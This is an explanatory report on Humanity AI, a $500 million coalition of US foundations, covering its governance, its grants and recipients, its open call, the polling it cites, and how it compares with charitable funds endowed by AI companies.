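# Humanity AI: the $500 million foundation coalition for people-centered AI

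## Who runs Humanity AI and where its $500 million sits

Humanity AI is a grantmaking initiative that ten American foundations announced on 14 October 2025. They pledged $500 million over five years to give people outside the technology industry more influence over who builds artificial intelligence, what rules govern it, and how schools and workplaces use it. Most of the ten are private foundations, which are charities funded by an endowment or a donor's fortune that give money to other organizations. The initiative has no legal existence of its own and is a project of Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors (RPA), a New York nonprofit that manages giving for other donors. On the evidence so far, most of the $500 million stays with the ten members, and each spends its share through its own process.

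These founding partners normally fund different things. *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025), the Mellon Foundation's version of the launch text, says the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation works on climate change, criminal justice, local news and corruption in Nigeria, and calls Mellon the largest supporter of the arts and humanities in the United States. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025), James Pollard of the Associated Press described the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network as funders that tackle inequality, and the Mozilla Foundation and Siegel Family Endowment as funders of equitable technology. The Kapor Foundation works on racial equity in the technology industry. According to Granted AI, a site that advises grant-seekers, the Doris Duke Foundation funds the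 arts, child well-being and conservation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funds science, conservation and child development, and the Lumina Foundation funds efforts to get more people through education after high school.

What they share is a list of five issue areas. The definitions here combine the wording of the MacArthur Foundation with that of Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025):

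- **Democracy:** protecting rights and democratic institutions, which includes openness about how AI is in use, access to trustworthy information, and free expression.
- **Education:** shaping AI in schools around the interests of all students, so that it widens access to knowledge.
- **Humanities and culture:** protecting the work of artists and other creators from theft and strengthening their ownership rights.
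- **Labor and economy:** steering AI toward helping people do their jobs, and away from replacing them.
- **Security:** holding those who build and deploy AI to high safety standards. MacArthur's examples are driverless cars and automated credit decisions; Omidyar Network's are risks in critical sectors such as energy.

Each member must make grants in at least one of the five areas. The rule is loose because the launch texts set no minimum sum and a member can meet it by staying in its usual field. Mellon could fund only the humanities, for example, and Lumina only education.

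### Who decides

MacArthur and Omidyar Network co-chair the initiative. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, and Michele Jawando have spoken publicly for it from the start. Jawando, a civil rights lawyer and former Google executive, was Omidyar Network's president at the launch and is now its chief executive.

The fullest account of Humanity AI's governance is *Executive Director*, a job advertisement by the search firm Perrett Laver. It describes a Steering Committee of funders that governs overall strategy, a wider group of funders that helps shape both the shared fund and the members' separate giving, and RPA, which provides operations and looks after the money.

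Katy Knight, president of Siegel Family Endowment, said in its announcement that the endowment was joining Humanity AI's "advisory board". Siegel did not explain how that board relates to the Steering Committee, and the announcements of October 2025, July 2026 and September 2026 do not list the members of either body. So it is unclear whether a smaller member can vote on strategy or only advise.

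Jawando seems to have done much of the donor recruiting. In a March 2026 story from Fine Day Radio, Mike Kubzansky, her predecessor as chief executive, credited her with bringing in several donors that had done little on AI before, including Doris Duke and Lumina. Kubzansky was praising his successor, but the claim fits what those two foundations usually fund.

The coalition has invited more funders since its first day, but there is little sign that any have joined. In July 2026 it described "a growing number of influential funding partners" but named only the original ten. The September announcement from Humanity AI (2026) also names only those ten. Both lists are headed "founding partners", so they would omit any later funder, but Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), published the same day as the September announcement, also credits "10 leading philanthropies".

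Omidyar Network announced Beth Goldberg's appointment as executive director on 29 July, nine months after the launch (*Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society*, 2026). Goldberg had spent eight years leading research and development at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds free, open-source tools. In her best-known project there, she worked with residents and elected officials in Bowling Green, Kentucky, to design an AI-assisted "digital town hall" for collecting and sorting the whole community's views online. Earlier she worked for the human rights organizations Article 19 and Freedom House.

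Goldberg's job description had grown in the meantime. In October 2025 the founders wanted a director who would concentrate on "funder engagement and learning", which meant keeping the members talking and bringing in new ones. By July 2026 the director was to "oversee" the strategy and the entire $500 million commitment. That seems to overstate her authority, since the Steering Committee governs strategy and the ten foundations decide on their own grants. Goldberg can probably run the staff and the shared fund within limits that the committee sets. She can only try to persuade the foundations how to spend the rest, unless the members have an unpublished agreement that gives her more power.

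### What the fiscal sponsor does

RPA is Humanity AI's fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends its legal standing to a project without any. The arrangement is common in American philanthropy, and in its usual form the money moves like this:

1. A foundation approves a grant. The legal recipient is RPA, and the stated purpose of the grant names the project.
2. RPA banks the money and reserves it for that project, normally keeping a percentage as its fee.
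3. RPA employs the project's staff, pays its bills and signs its contracts.
4. The project's staff and its committee of funders choose whom to support.
5. RPA checks that the recipient and the purpose qualify as charitable, signs the grant agreement and pays.

RPA is therefore the legal grantmaker for pooled grants made under Humanity AI's name. The founders describe these same grants differently. Omidyar Network and Mellon wrote that RPA would make them, while MacArthur wrote that Humanity AI would.

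Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors (RPA) does this kind of work routinely. In *Meet Our Team*, as it stood in late 2024, RPA reported that it sponsored over 100 projects and advised on or managed more than $500 million a year in giving. A list of past MacArthur Foundation grants to RPA includes several other groups of funders that worked through it, among them the Fund for Shared Insight, which six funders started in 2014. The arrangement is attractive because a coalition can start quickly, using RPA's legal status instead of setting up its own tax exemption, board and payroll. It can also close after five years without having to dissolve a charity.

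This arrangement makes it harder for outsiders to trace the money. Nonprofit foundations must file public tax returns and pay out a minimum share of their assets each year, as AFP noted in Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). A private foundation's return lists each grant with its recipient and purpose. It will show the foundation's payment to RPA and its own AI grants, but the foundation need not mark which of those grants it counts toward Humanity AI. RPA's return covers all its projects together, need not sort the grants by project, and omits donors' names from the public copy. Humanity AI files no return of its own. Adding up the returns can also count the same dollar twice, once when a member pays RPA and again when RPA pays a grantee. With the usual extensions, returns for 2026 can arrive as late as November 2027.

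The foundations' online grant lists are quicker, but a search for grants to "Humanity AI" can easily miss entries that may list RPA as the grantee. For example, a Ford Foundation entry for a different funders' group lists RPA as the grantee of $750,000 and names the group only in the description of the grant's purpose.

### Two ways of spending one pledge

The coalition makes grants in two ways. In the pooled fund, several foundations pay into one account at RPA, and grants are made in the initiative's name. In aligned grantmaking, a member uses its own budget and process to fund organizations it has chosen, and counts those grants toward the shared aims. Mark Sullivan described both methods at the launch in Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*, and reported that members would get input from the group on their own grants. Aligned grants were to begin in the fall of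 2025 and pooled grants in 2026.

Siegel is the clearest example because it published figures for both routes. It committed $1 million "to join Humanity AI". This money probably goes into the pool at RPA, because Siegel set it apart from its aligned grants, though it did not say so outright. In the pool, the $1 million would mix with other members' money, and Siegel would have only a share in deciding where it goes.

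Separately, Siegel said it would continue making aligned grants and pointed to more than $10 million in recent ones. The recipients include the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Quill.org, which makes writing tools for schools. RPA plays no part in these grants. Joshua Elder, who heads Siegel's grantmaking, said the coalition lets members learn from one another "while maintaining our individual grantmaking strategies". The aligned grants Siegel lists are at least ten times the size of its contribution to the common effort, though it made them before the five years began.

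The Packard Foundation's *Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors* lists 30 grants to RPA worth about $41.7 million, including a 2025 grant of $2.3 million over 60 months for Humanity AI. In May 2026, the list of grants to RPA on MacArthur's website had no entry for Humanity AI, but that list stopped at 2024 and may have been out of date.

These sums are small relative to the pledge. Ten equal shares of $500 million would be $50 million each, while Siegel and Packard's published contributions to the common effort total $3.3 million. The pool's visible spending is also modest. The coalition announced a little over $18 million in pooled grants in May 2026, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, and opened a $10 million competition in September. Even if the $10 million is additional, the total is about $28 million, less than 6 percent of the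 pledge. The pool has four more years to grow, but it would have to become about nine times as large to hold half of the pledged money.

The whole $500 million is therefore not a pooled fund, though some grant-advice sites call it one. Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* described Humanity AI as "a true pooled fund" and contrasted it with earlier coalitions in which each foundation controlled its own money. But the ten members do control their own aligned grants. In February 2026, Granted AI correctly explained that aligned money means ten separate application routes, each with its own deadlines and criteria. A nonprofit that thinks all the money is pooled may wait for Humanity AI's next competition, even though most of it is available only from the individual foundations.

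The coalition has not published the split between pooled and aligned money. Its announcements also don't give each member's share of the $500 million or the total aligned grants that members have counted so far.

### How much of the money is new

The launch texts promised "new investments", and in February 2026 the MacArthur Foundation raised the figure to "more than $500 million in new investments" over five years. None of the announcements defines "new". In the weakest sense, it could cover any grant that a foundation had not yet awarded in October 2025, including the renewal of an old one. In a stronger sense, it could mean money that the foundation would otherwise have spent on something other than AI. In the strongest sense, it could mean an increase in the foundation's total giving.

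The ten members could keep their pledge without increasing their total giving, by steering or simply labeling part of what they must spend anyway. The pledge comes to $100 million a year from all ten combined. American law requires a private foundation to pay out roughly 5 percent of its investment assets each year. Palfrey told Fast Company that MacArthur has about $9 billion in assets, which means it alone must pay out some $450 million a year.

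Several members were already funding AI work before the launch. Siegel had made $10 million in earlier grants and promised to "continue" that work. Omidyar Network had built a $30 million portfolio in generative AI, according to Fine Day Radio. In 2023, ten philanthropies, including Ford and Packard, jointly committed more than $200 million to reducing harms from AI, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. If grants under that pledge were still going out after October 2025, some of them could count toward both totals.

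Some of the $500 million is very likely new money for AI work, especially at MacArthur, Doris Duke and Lumina. If Kubzansky was right that Doris Duke and Lumina had hardly worked on AI, then almost anything they now spend on it is new to the field, even if it comes out of their arts or education budgets. MacArthur used the launch to advertise for a director of a new program, AI Opportunity, on who creates, uses and benefits from AI, and foundations do not usually hire a program director just to relabel old grants. Calculating the amount of new money would require each member's AI giving in the years before the launch and a rule for which later grants count, and the coalition's announcements contain neither.

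## The grants made so far and how recipients are chosen

Since the launch, MacArthur and Humanity AI's pooled fund have awarded about $18.1 million to 17 organizations. MacArthur gave $10 million of this in grants aligned with Humanity AI's aims, and the pooled fund awarded the rest in May 2026. Most of the money has gone to established research and policy organizations that the funders seem to have picked themselves. The coalition also ran a $10 million open competition designed for groups that have had little say over AI, which stopped taking applications on 21 October.

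### MacArthur's aligned grants

The MacArthur Foundation announced its aligned grants in February 2026. More than half of the money went to three recipients, which received $2 million each. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of large technology companies, is expanding its work on national security and AI. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, is helping decision-makers understand how AI is changing society and write policy for it. The London School of Economics is setting up a global forum on AI and social science.

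Three more organizations received $1 million each. New America, another think tank, is holding a series of international dialogues on AI and geopolitics. The Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, is expanding a network of reporters who investigate AI's effects. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth is studying how to measure AI's effects on the economy and the workforce. The last two recipients received $500,000 each. Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of data and automation, received its grant for work on civic engagement. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which applies statistics to evidence of abuses, received its grant to build AI infrastructure for civil society.

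MacArthur called these grants "representative" of an initial portfolio. But the eight add up to exactly $10 million, so the list is probably complete.

The London grant is an example of the freedom that aligned grantmaking leaves to members. Humanity AI says it supports U.S.-based efforts, and it limited its own competition to American applicants, but MacArthur could still fund a British university from its own budget.

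No other member seems to have published a comparable list since the launch, though some are clearly funding AI work. In August 2026, for example, HathiTrust, a nonprofit library of 19 million digitized books, announced a five-year, $5 million grant from Mellon. HathiTrust and its partners will use AI to improve book descriptions and search, and will supply lawful text to researchers, including those who build specialized language models (Vautour, 2026, *Northeastern Library, Partners Receive Grant to Deliver AI-Enabled Access to Digital Books*). A week later, Emory announced a $1.8 million Mellon grant to support a network of Atlanta universities and a local company in which humanities scholars work with community groups and city government on AI (Emory News, 2026, *Mellon Foundation awards Emory $1.8 million to expand ethical AI research*).

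Both grants fit the coalition's humanities and culture area and together total $6.8 million, but it is unclear whether Mellon counts either toward the pledge. The Emory grant builds on $1.3 million that Mellon gave the same network in 2023, two years before Humanity AI existed. If Mellon does count the Emory grant, that part of the pledge would extend support it had already been giving.

### The first pooled grants

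Humanity AI announced $18 million in pooled grants on 12 May 2026, but only about $8 million of that had recipients. The other $10 million was the budget for the open competition, which did not begin until September.

The members published slightly different versions of the announcement. Omidyar Network named seven recipients of $500,000 and Mellon named nine, each presenting its list as a selection. The Ford Foundation named all ten:

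- AI Now Institute, for policy research on AI's effects on labor, climate and government.
- Center for Democracy and Technology, for advocacy on civil rights and liberties in AI law and regulation.
- Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, for work on accountability and repair after harms from AI and other digital technology.
- Council on Foreign Relations, for LEAD AI, which produces policy analysis and public discussion of AI.
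- Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute, for connecting researchers who work with and within communities.
- Kinfolk Tech, for art and technology projects about how people remember the past.
- Partnership on AI, for joint research by companies, academics, civil society and the media.
- Pulitzer Center, for training and connecting journalists who cover AI.
- Student Defense, for guidance to colleges that are adopting AI, especially those with few resources.
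- TechEquity, for holding the technology industry accountable for its economic effects.

Those ten grants total $5 million. Ford's list also includes $3 million for a program called AI Civics, which brings the sum to the advertised $8 million.

Ford reports 12 grantee organizations, two more than the list of $500,000 grants. The other two are almost certainly the partners in AI Civics, since each announced its own grant from Humanity AI. Data & Society (2026), which leads the program, reported $2 million and described itself as one of the groups in the first round of pooled funding. The Digital Public Library of America, a nonprofit that works with libraries on access to digital knowledge, received $1.1 million, according to the Japanese National Diet Library's *米国デジタル公共図書館(DPLA)、Humanity AIから110万ドルの助成金を受領* (2026). The two grants total $3.1 million, so the coalition probably rounded the program's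 cost down. The extra $100,000 would also explain why it said "more than" $18 million.

AI Civics is the largest project in the pool. Data & Society plans to spend two years teaching people how to influence local decisions about AI, such as what a school district buys or how an employer monitors staff. It is starting in libraries and plans to bring in labor organizations, faith groups and educators later. The idea came partly from public events that Data & Society held with the New York Public Library in the fall of 2025, where audience members asked for ways to get involved in governing AI. Meg Young, who leads the program, said that many people feel "forced into a reactive position" as schools and workplaces adopt AI without consulting them.

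Some of the $500,000 grants have much more specific purposes than others. Student Defense (2026), a legal advocacy group for students, is spending its grant on an existing project that brings college leaders together to write guidance on AI and has already produced a "Student AI Bill of Rights". Partnership on AI (2026) listed three questions it is working on: how workers can steer AI development, how AI systems can help people tell what is authentic, and how to assess AI agents early in their development. TechEquity's purpose is broad enough to serve as its mission statement. Such grants are probably general support, which a nonprofit can spend on salaries or rent as well as on projects.

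All ten recipients got $500,000, though they vary widely in size. That amount matters far less to the Council on Foreign Relations, a century-old institution with a large endowment, than to a small arts group like Kinfolk Tech. The coalition seems to have chosen a standard sum without trying to match each grant to the recipient's needs.

### How the coalition picked the May recipients

The coalition seems to have chosen the May recipients without inviting applications. The closest to a published reason is the announcement's statement that every recipient has an established and "deep ability to shape the conversation on AI". MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI* uses almost the same words and adds that the grantees can "lead the sector". The funders did not say in the announcements who made the decisions or which other organizations they considered.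 The Steering Committee probably chose the recipients, since Goldberg had not yet started.

At least four of the 12 grantees had already received money from a coalition member. AI Now, Data & Society and the Pulitzer Center had received MacArthur's aligned grants three months earlier, and the Center for Democracy and Technology was on Siegel's list of past grantees. This is normal in philanthropy, since funders that want to move quickly go to groups whose work they know. But it is in tension with the initiative's aim of giving more people influence over AI. A record of shaping the conversation is a reason to expect good work from a grantee, but selecting for it favors organizations that are already influential.

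Siegel Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* makes the bolder claim that the May grants are not "for thought pieces about what AI should be" but go to organizations that are shifting the balance of power. That is a fair description of TechEquity and Student Defense, but a poor one of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose grant pays for ideas, analysis and discussion.

### The open call

Humanity AI opened its competition, "Communities Leading on AI", on 10 September 2026 and gave applicants just under six weeks to apply. The competition covers three of the coalition's five issue areas: education, labor and economy, and humanities and culture. The other two are democracy and security.

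The main test is whether a project is "community-led". Humanity AI defines this to mean that the people most affected by AI set the goals, shape the approach and do the work, and are not just consulted. In education, for example, the coalition is most interested in projects run by students, teachers and the organizations that represent them.

Each project must also take one of three approaches, though it doesn't have to use AI. The first is to change the rules for AI. For example, a coalition of teachers might hold an assembly to write guidelines for schools, or workers might organize for enforceable standards on the job. The second is to build AI on a community's own terms, such as by creating a dataset whose contributors all gave consent or evaluating how well a model serves people whom developers usually overlook. The third is to resist AI that a community does not want, such as automated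 surveillance at work.

When a project depends on an AI model, Humanity AI gives priority to open-weight and open-source models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so others can run and adapt it on their own machines. Open-source usually means that the developer also releases the code and other materials needed to study or rebuild the model. The coalition reasons that a community cannot really control a tool if a company can change its price or behavior, or withdraw it. Projects built on a company's closed model can still apply. Among technical projects, the coalition also prefers infrastructure, such as datasets and audit methods, to finished products. It will consider a product only if it is novel, fills a gap, and is designed jointly with the people who will use it.

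The call excludes projects that mainly teach AI literacy (the knowledge and skills to use AI tools) or mainly promote the adoption of particular tools, as well as research that does not advance community leadership and action. The coalition did not apply these limits to its earlier grants. Omidyar Network's version of the May announcement lists "literacy" as one aim of AI Civics, and the National Diet Library reported that the Digital Public Library of America will help people learn to use and evaluate AI tools. MacArthur's grants for a social science forum and for economic measurement would probably have failed the research rule.

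The lead applicant must be a U.S.-based charity with 501(c)(3) status, the tax category that covers most American nonprofits. Individuals can apply through a fiscal sponsor or another charity. The charity requirement may be awkward in the labor category, where the coalition wants projects led by workers. American unions normally have a different tax status, so a union would seem to need a charity as the lead applicant.

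Applicants choose from three funding bands, for projects of up to three years:

- $75,000 to $150,000, for pilots, new organizations and individual practitioners.
- $150,000 to $500,000, for work that needs dedicated staff or sustained time.
- $500,000 to $1 million, for coalitions and for long or technically demanding projects.

The coalition has not reserved money for any band, so the number of winners could vary widely. The budget would cover 10 grants at the maximum size, 20 at the $500,000 that most of the May recipients got, or 133 at the minimum. The OpenAI Foundation's fund for community nonprofits split $50 million among 163 groups in October 2026, an average of about $307,000 each, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). At that average, Humanity AI could fund about 32 grants.

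Lever for Change, a nonprofit affiliate of MacArthur that runs grant competitions for donors, hosts the application form and a tool for checking eligibility. In some earlier competitions, including one for the donor MacKenzie Scott, Lever for Change had applicants score one another's proposals before an outside panel judged the strongest. A similar process here would give people outside the ten foundations some influence over the pool for the first time.

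Humanity AI does not appear to have announced any winners by early December, about six weeks after the deadline. Competitions of this kind often take several months to judge.

### What kinds of work the money supports

The table below sorts the 17 recipients by the main purpose of their grants. Some could fit in more than one row. For example, Data & Society is a research institute, but both of its grants are for public engagement.

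| Type of work | Recipients | MacArthur's aligned grants | Pooled grants, May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy research, advocacy and expert forums | AI Now, Brookings, London School of Economics, New America, Equitable Growth, Center for Democracy and Technology, Council on Foreign Relations, Partnership on AI, TechEquity | $8.0 million | $2.5 million | $10.5 million |
| Public engagement and community organizing | Data & Society, Digital Public Library of America, DAIR, Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | $0.5 million | $4.1 million | $4.6 million |
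| Journalism | Pulitzer Center | $1.0 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Guidance for colleges | Student Defense | none | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Arts and culture | Kinfolk Tech | none | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Technical work | Human Rights Data Analysis Group | $0.5 million | none | $0.5 million |

Policy work and expert forums receive 58 percent of the money, mostly because of MacArthur. The pooled fund instead gives about half of its money to public engagement and organizing, most of that to AI Civics. The three organizations that received both kinds of grant, AI Now, Data & Society and the Pulitzer Center, received a combined $6.5 million, more than a third of the total.

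Education and culture are two of the coalition's five priorities, but the only recipients working mainly in those fields are Student Defense and Kinfolk Tech, which received a combined $1 million. Technical work has received even less. These gaps may be why the open call covers education and culture and invites communities to build datasets and audits. If so, the call will change the mix of grants considerably, since its $10 million is more than the pool has awarded to date.

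### How fast the money is moving

The pool has committed $18.1 million, or 3.6 percent of the $500 million pledge. This includes the $10 million for the open call. MacArthur's aligned grants bring the known total to $28.1 million, or 5.6 percent. By early December 2026, nearly 14 months into the five years, an even pace would have required about $114 million.

However, the 3.6 percent is a poor measure of total spending because it leaves out every aligned grant. The pool was also likely to start slowly, since the founders had planned no pooled grants before 2026. A foundation could also count a multiyear grant, such as HathiTrust's $5 million over five years, either in full when it signs the agreement or gradually as it pays.

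More encouragingly, MacArthur announced $10 million in grants within four months of the launch, which would be its share for a full year if the ten members split the pledge equally. The coalition could be roughly on schedule if the other nine are giving at a similar rate without labeling their grants. The members would need to have made about $100 million in aligned grants by now. Mellon's gifts to HathiTrust and Emory make it plausible that the members have given a good part of that, but their announcements identify only a small fraction of it.

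## The coalition's case for public control of AI, and the objections

Humanity AI's leaders argue that people can choose how AI develops, that a few companies now make those choices, and that charitable money can give others a say. Surveys support the claim that Americans are uneasy about AI, but they don't show that people want this remedy. The coalition's best answer to its much richer rivals is that it can pay for work an AI company would rather not see funded.

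### The argument

In the MacArthur Foundation's version of the launch announcement, Michele Jawando said, "AI is not destiny, it is design." For example, a company can build a language model into software that helps paralegals draft documents or sell the same model as a replacement for paralegals, and the technology does not determine which it does.

The coalition argues that a small group of executives currently makes the decisions about AI. John Palfrey said that the stakes are "too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies". When Omidyar Network announced her appointment, Beth Goldberg said that people hear that AI benefits them but have little say in what it does to their livelihoods, classrooms and democracy.

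The coalition doubts that companies will choose well without the public's help, because their incentive is profit. Palfrey told Fast Company that investing in AI to make money is "all fine", but he thinks profit leaves important things undone. In *Future Problem-Solving* (2025), he wrote that digital technologies have largely served private ends in recent decades, and that private markets alone will not produce the better future he hopes for. At the launch, Jawando pointed to OpenAI, which had just shown ChatGPT selling goods from Etsy and ordering food from Uber Eats. She would rather see AI applied to problems like access to healthcare and housing.

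That example is partly out of date. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, now lists curing diseases among its three main programs, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, does its own biomedical research. The argument is stronger for work that no customer will pay for and that AI companies have reason to dislike, such as helping employees bargain over automation.

Governments could step in where markets fail, but Jawando said in an Associated Press story carried by Cheddar that the Trump administration was rolling back regulation to speed up AI construction. That was one reason, she said, that the foundations saw a need for more money and collaboration. She also thinks companies would gain from spreading AI's benefits widely, because people left out of earlier industrial revolutions turned against those revolutions. If she is right, a company that held back would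 bear the loss alone but share the public goodwill with the others, so outside pressure could leave even the companies better off.

Nabiha Syed, who leads the Mozilla Foundation, has a background in media law and journalism. MIT Solve's *Nabiha Syed on Human-Scale AI and What We Shouldn't Build* introduces her as someone who has spent three careers asking whether technology gives people power or quietly takes it away. As the title suggests, the interview also covers things that nobody should build. The public has a real choice only if it can refuse, and the coalition's open call accordingly accepts projects that resist unwanted AI.

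### Talent, public voice and public goods

The coalition has three strategies for turning money into influence, which the Siegel Family Endowment labels talent, public voice and public good. The coalition calls them "levers" on its homepage, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Humanity AI*.

Talent means widening the group of people who make the key decisions about AI. In practice, this starts with paying for expertise outside AI companies. Lawmakers often get their technical advice from the AI industry, and the AI Now Institute, which has received both aligned and pooled grants, offers them another source. Jawando told Fast Company that scientists, researchers and advocates raise the issues, policymakers act on them, and companies then have a reason to "do the right thing".

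Public voice means strengthening organizations that bring affected people together, so that officials and companies find them harder to ignore. Some of these organizations press for laws. Siegel Endowment says the Center for Democracy and Technology and TechEquity turn communities' needs into regulatory requirements. Others try to influence the employers and public bodies that buy AI. If a school district refuses to sign a contract without privacy protections, the seller must offer them or lose the sale, whether or not Congress passes a law.

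Fast Company named two organizations that the coalition planned to fund for this sort of work. The Electronic Privacy Information Center defends the right to data privacy, and the Berkeley Labor Center measures AI's effects on workers and trains union organizers. Neither is on the lists of recipients published so far, though a coalition member could have funded them without announcing it.

Public goods are shared resources, such as datasets and computing power, that people outside the companies own or control. They give users an alternative. The open call favors open-weight models for the same reason. Siegel also counts "clear rules" against the most harmful uses of AI as public goods, though governments would have to make them.

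The coalition has done least on public goods, since only one of the 17 known recipients received its grant mainly for technical work. Money also matters most for this strategy, because computing power costs far more than policy research.

All three strategies work only if someone with power over a company, usually a legislator, a regulator or a large customer, is willing to use that power. None of them gives the public a direct vote on what the company builds.

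### What the Pew surveys show

The coalition cites polling by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center to show that the public wants this. In its announcement of the May grants, the Ford Foundation said that half of American adults are more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, and that 55 percent want more control over how it is used in their lives.

The first figure comes from a survey of 5,023 adults that the Pew Research Center (2025) ran from 9 to 15 June 2025. The Ford Foundation attributes the 55 percent to "additional research", probably a survey that Pew ran in August 2024. A majority in the June 2025 survey also wanted more control.

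The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021, when the Pew Research Center first asked, to 50 percent in 2025. By then Democrats and Republicans were about equally concerned. The share had risen from 31 percent in 2021 to 51 percent among Democrats, and had fallen 9 points since 2023 among Republicans.

The coalition could now cite newer numbers from Pew, which surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, according to the survey firm SSRS. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, Park (2026) reported for Pew that concern is rising among young adults, who worry about jobs.

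Poll results on AI depend a good deal on the wording, but the finding that more Americans view AI negatively than positively seems solid. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five high-quality surveys that asked about AI in different ways. Many people choose a neutral answer when they can, which shrinks the positive share, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

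So the unease is real, widespread and lasting, but the coalition reads more into it. Siegel Endowment wrote that people are not rejecting AI wholesale but are rejecting "the current power dynamics". Pew's 2025 results support the claim that people are not rejecting AI wholesale, since Americans saw a role for it in some areas of society. The claim about power dynamics is a guess about motives. Someone can be more concerned than excited because AI might erode creative thinking, as about half of Americans expected in 2025, or because it might take their job, without having a view on who should govern it.

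Wanting "more control" is also ambiguous. It could mean wanting to switch off the AI summaries on one's phone or wanting a federal regulator, and neither implies support for foundations funding advocacy groups on the public's behalf. To test its case properly, the coalition would need a poll asking people whom they trust to make decisions about AI, with options including companies, elected officials, unions and nonprofits.

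### Whether $500 million is enough to matter

The pledge is tiny next to the industry's spending. Fast Company pointed out that it is a quarter of the seed round (the first big investment) of one AI startup, Thinking Machines Lab. Palfrey conceded that even if MacArthur put its entire $9 billion into AI, it would not come close to matching what the companies and their investors are spending.

Jawando replies that the coalition wants to widen the debate, to "pull up a few more chairs at the table", not to match the industry's spending. This is a good answer as far as policy is concerned, because a legal brief or a model contract for school districts costs almost nothing compared with a data center, and a law binds a company however much it has invested. The coalition's budget is better compared with what the industry spends on influencing policy, which is far less than it spends on chips.

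Even there, the coalition is at a disadvantage, because American tax law generally stops private foundations from earmarking grants for lobbying and bars charities from supporting candidates. AI companies and their executives can do both. Palfrey's reply also hardly applies to public goods, where the coalition would be competing with the industry for computing power. With $100 million a year for all its work, it can probably afford useful datasets and audits but not frontier models.

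### Charitable funds with a stake in AI companies

The coalition also has much less money than the charitable funds that AI companies have endowed with their own shares. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26 percent of OpenAI. According to an AFP story carried by eNCA, that stake was worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in 2025, which is more than the Gates Foundation's endowment and 260 times Humanity AI's pledge. If the foundation gave away 5 percent of that each year, roughly the rate the law sets for private foundations, it would spend $6.5 billion a year. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) notes that the foundation can also appoint OpenAI's board.

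Anthropic followed on 18 October 2026, committing 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Estimates of the stake's worth differ because they assume different values for the company. Olson assumed that Anthropic would go public at $2 trillion, which gave $100 billion. By mid-November the company was aiming for about $1.4 trillion, so AFP's figure was $70 billion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that it debuted at $1.5 trillion, which makes the stake worth about $75 billion. Pillai (2026), in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, had put the stake at $48 billion, presumably using an earlier private valuation.

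The stake could grow faster than the company. Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the shares each time the company's value rises 50 percent above a set baseline. If the baseline were $2 trillion, for example, and the company grew to $3 trillion, the stake could rise from $100 billion to $210 billion.

These figures are share values, though, and grants will come much more slowly. Three days after the pledge, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or whom it would support.

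The OpenAI Foundation already funds the kind of groups that Humanity AI wants to reach. Its People-First AI Fund awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organizations in December 2025 and later added $9.5 million, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. In October 2026 the fund gave another $50 million to 163 nonprofits, bringing its total to $100 million, more than five times what Humanity AI's pool has committed.

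The OpenAI Foundation describes its aims in terms similar to Humanity AI's, saying that communities, educators and workers should shape AI. But its grants mostly help nonprofits find uses for AI. JustFix, a New York group, is exploring tools that help renters understand their rent records and navigate eviction. The Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable. Humanity AI's open call, by contrast, excludes projects that mainly promote particular tools.

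The OpenAI Foundation's grants are unrestricted, and the foundation says recipients may choose any company's tools or none, so the grants are not a disguised sales campaign. Anthropic's Claude Corps program is closer to one. Fortune (2026) reported that it would give at least 400 nonprofits $10,000 each and free credits to use Claude.

Independent foundations are free to fund a company's opponents. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's share value, so a grant for a campaign to restrict OpenAI's products could shrink the foundation's own endowment. The foundation might still fund such a campaign, but a nonprofit planning one would be sensible to look elsewhere. Anthropic's fund is tied even more closely to its company, because it is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told AFP that under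 this arrangement "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary".

Wolfolds also warned that nonprofits tend to reshape their programs to suit whoever has money. If so, independent money becomes more valuable as company-endowed funds grow, because fewer groups will want to do work that those funds might not support. The growth of these funds also makes the coalition's job harder, since its open call offers $10 million and one company-endowed fund in the field just gave away five times as much.

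The coalition is not fully independent of AI companies. Goldberg came from a Google unit, Jawando once worked for Google, and Mozilla has long depended on Google for most of its revenue. Partnership on AI, one of the May grantees, has AI companies among its members. Still, no AI developer controls the coalition's overall budget, and the ten foundations don't all depend on one company's success.

### Whether foundations are any more accountable

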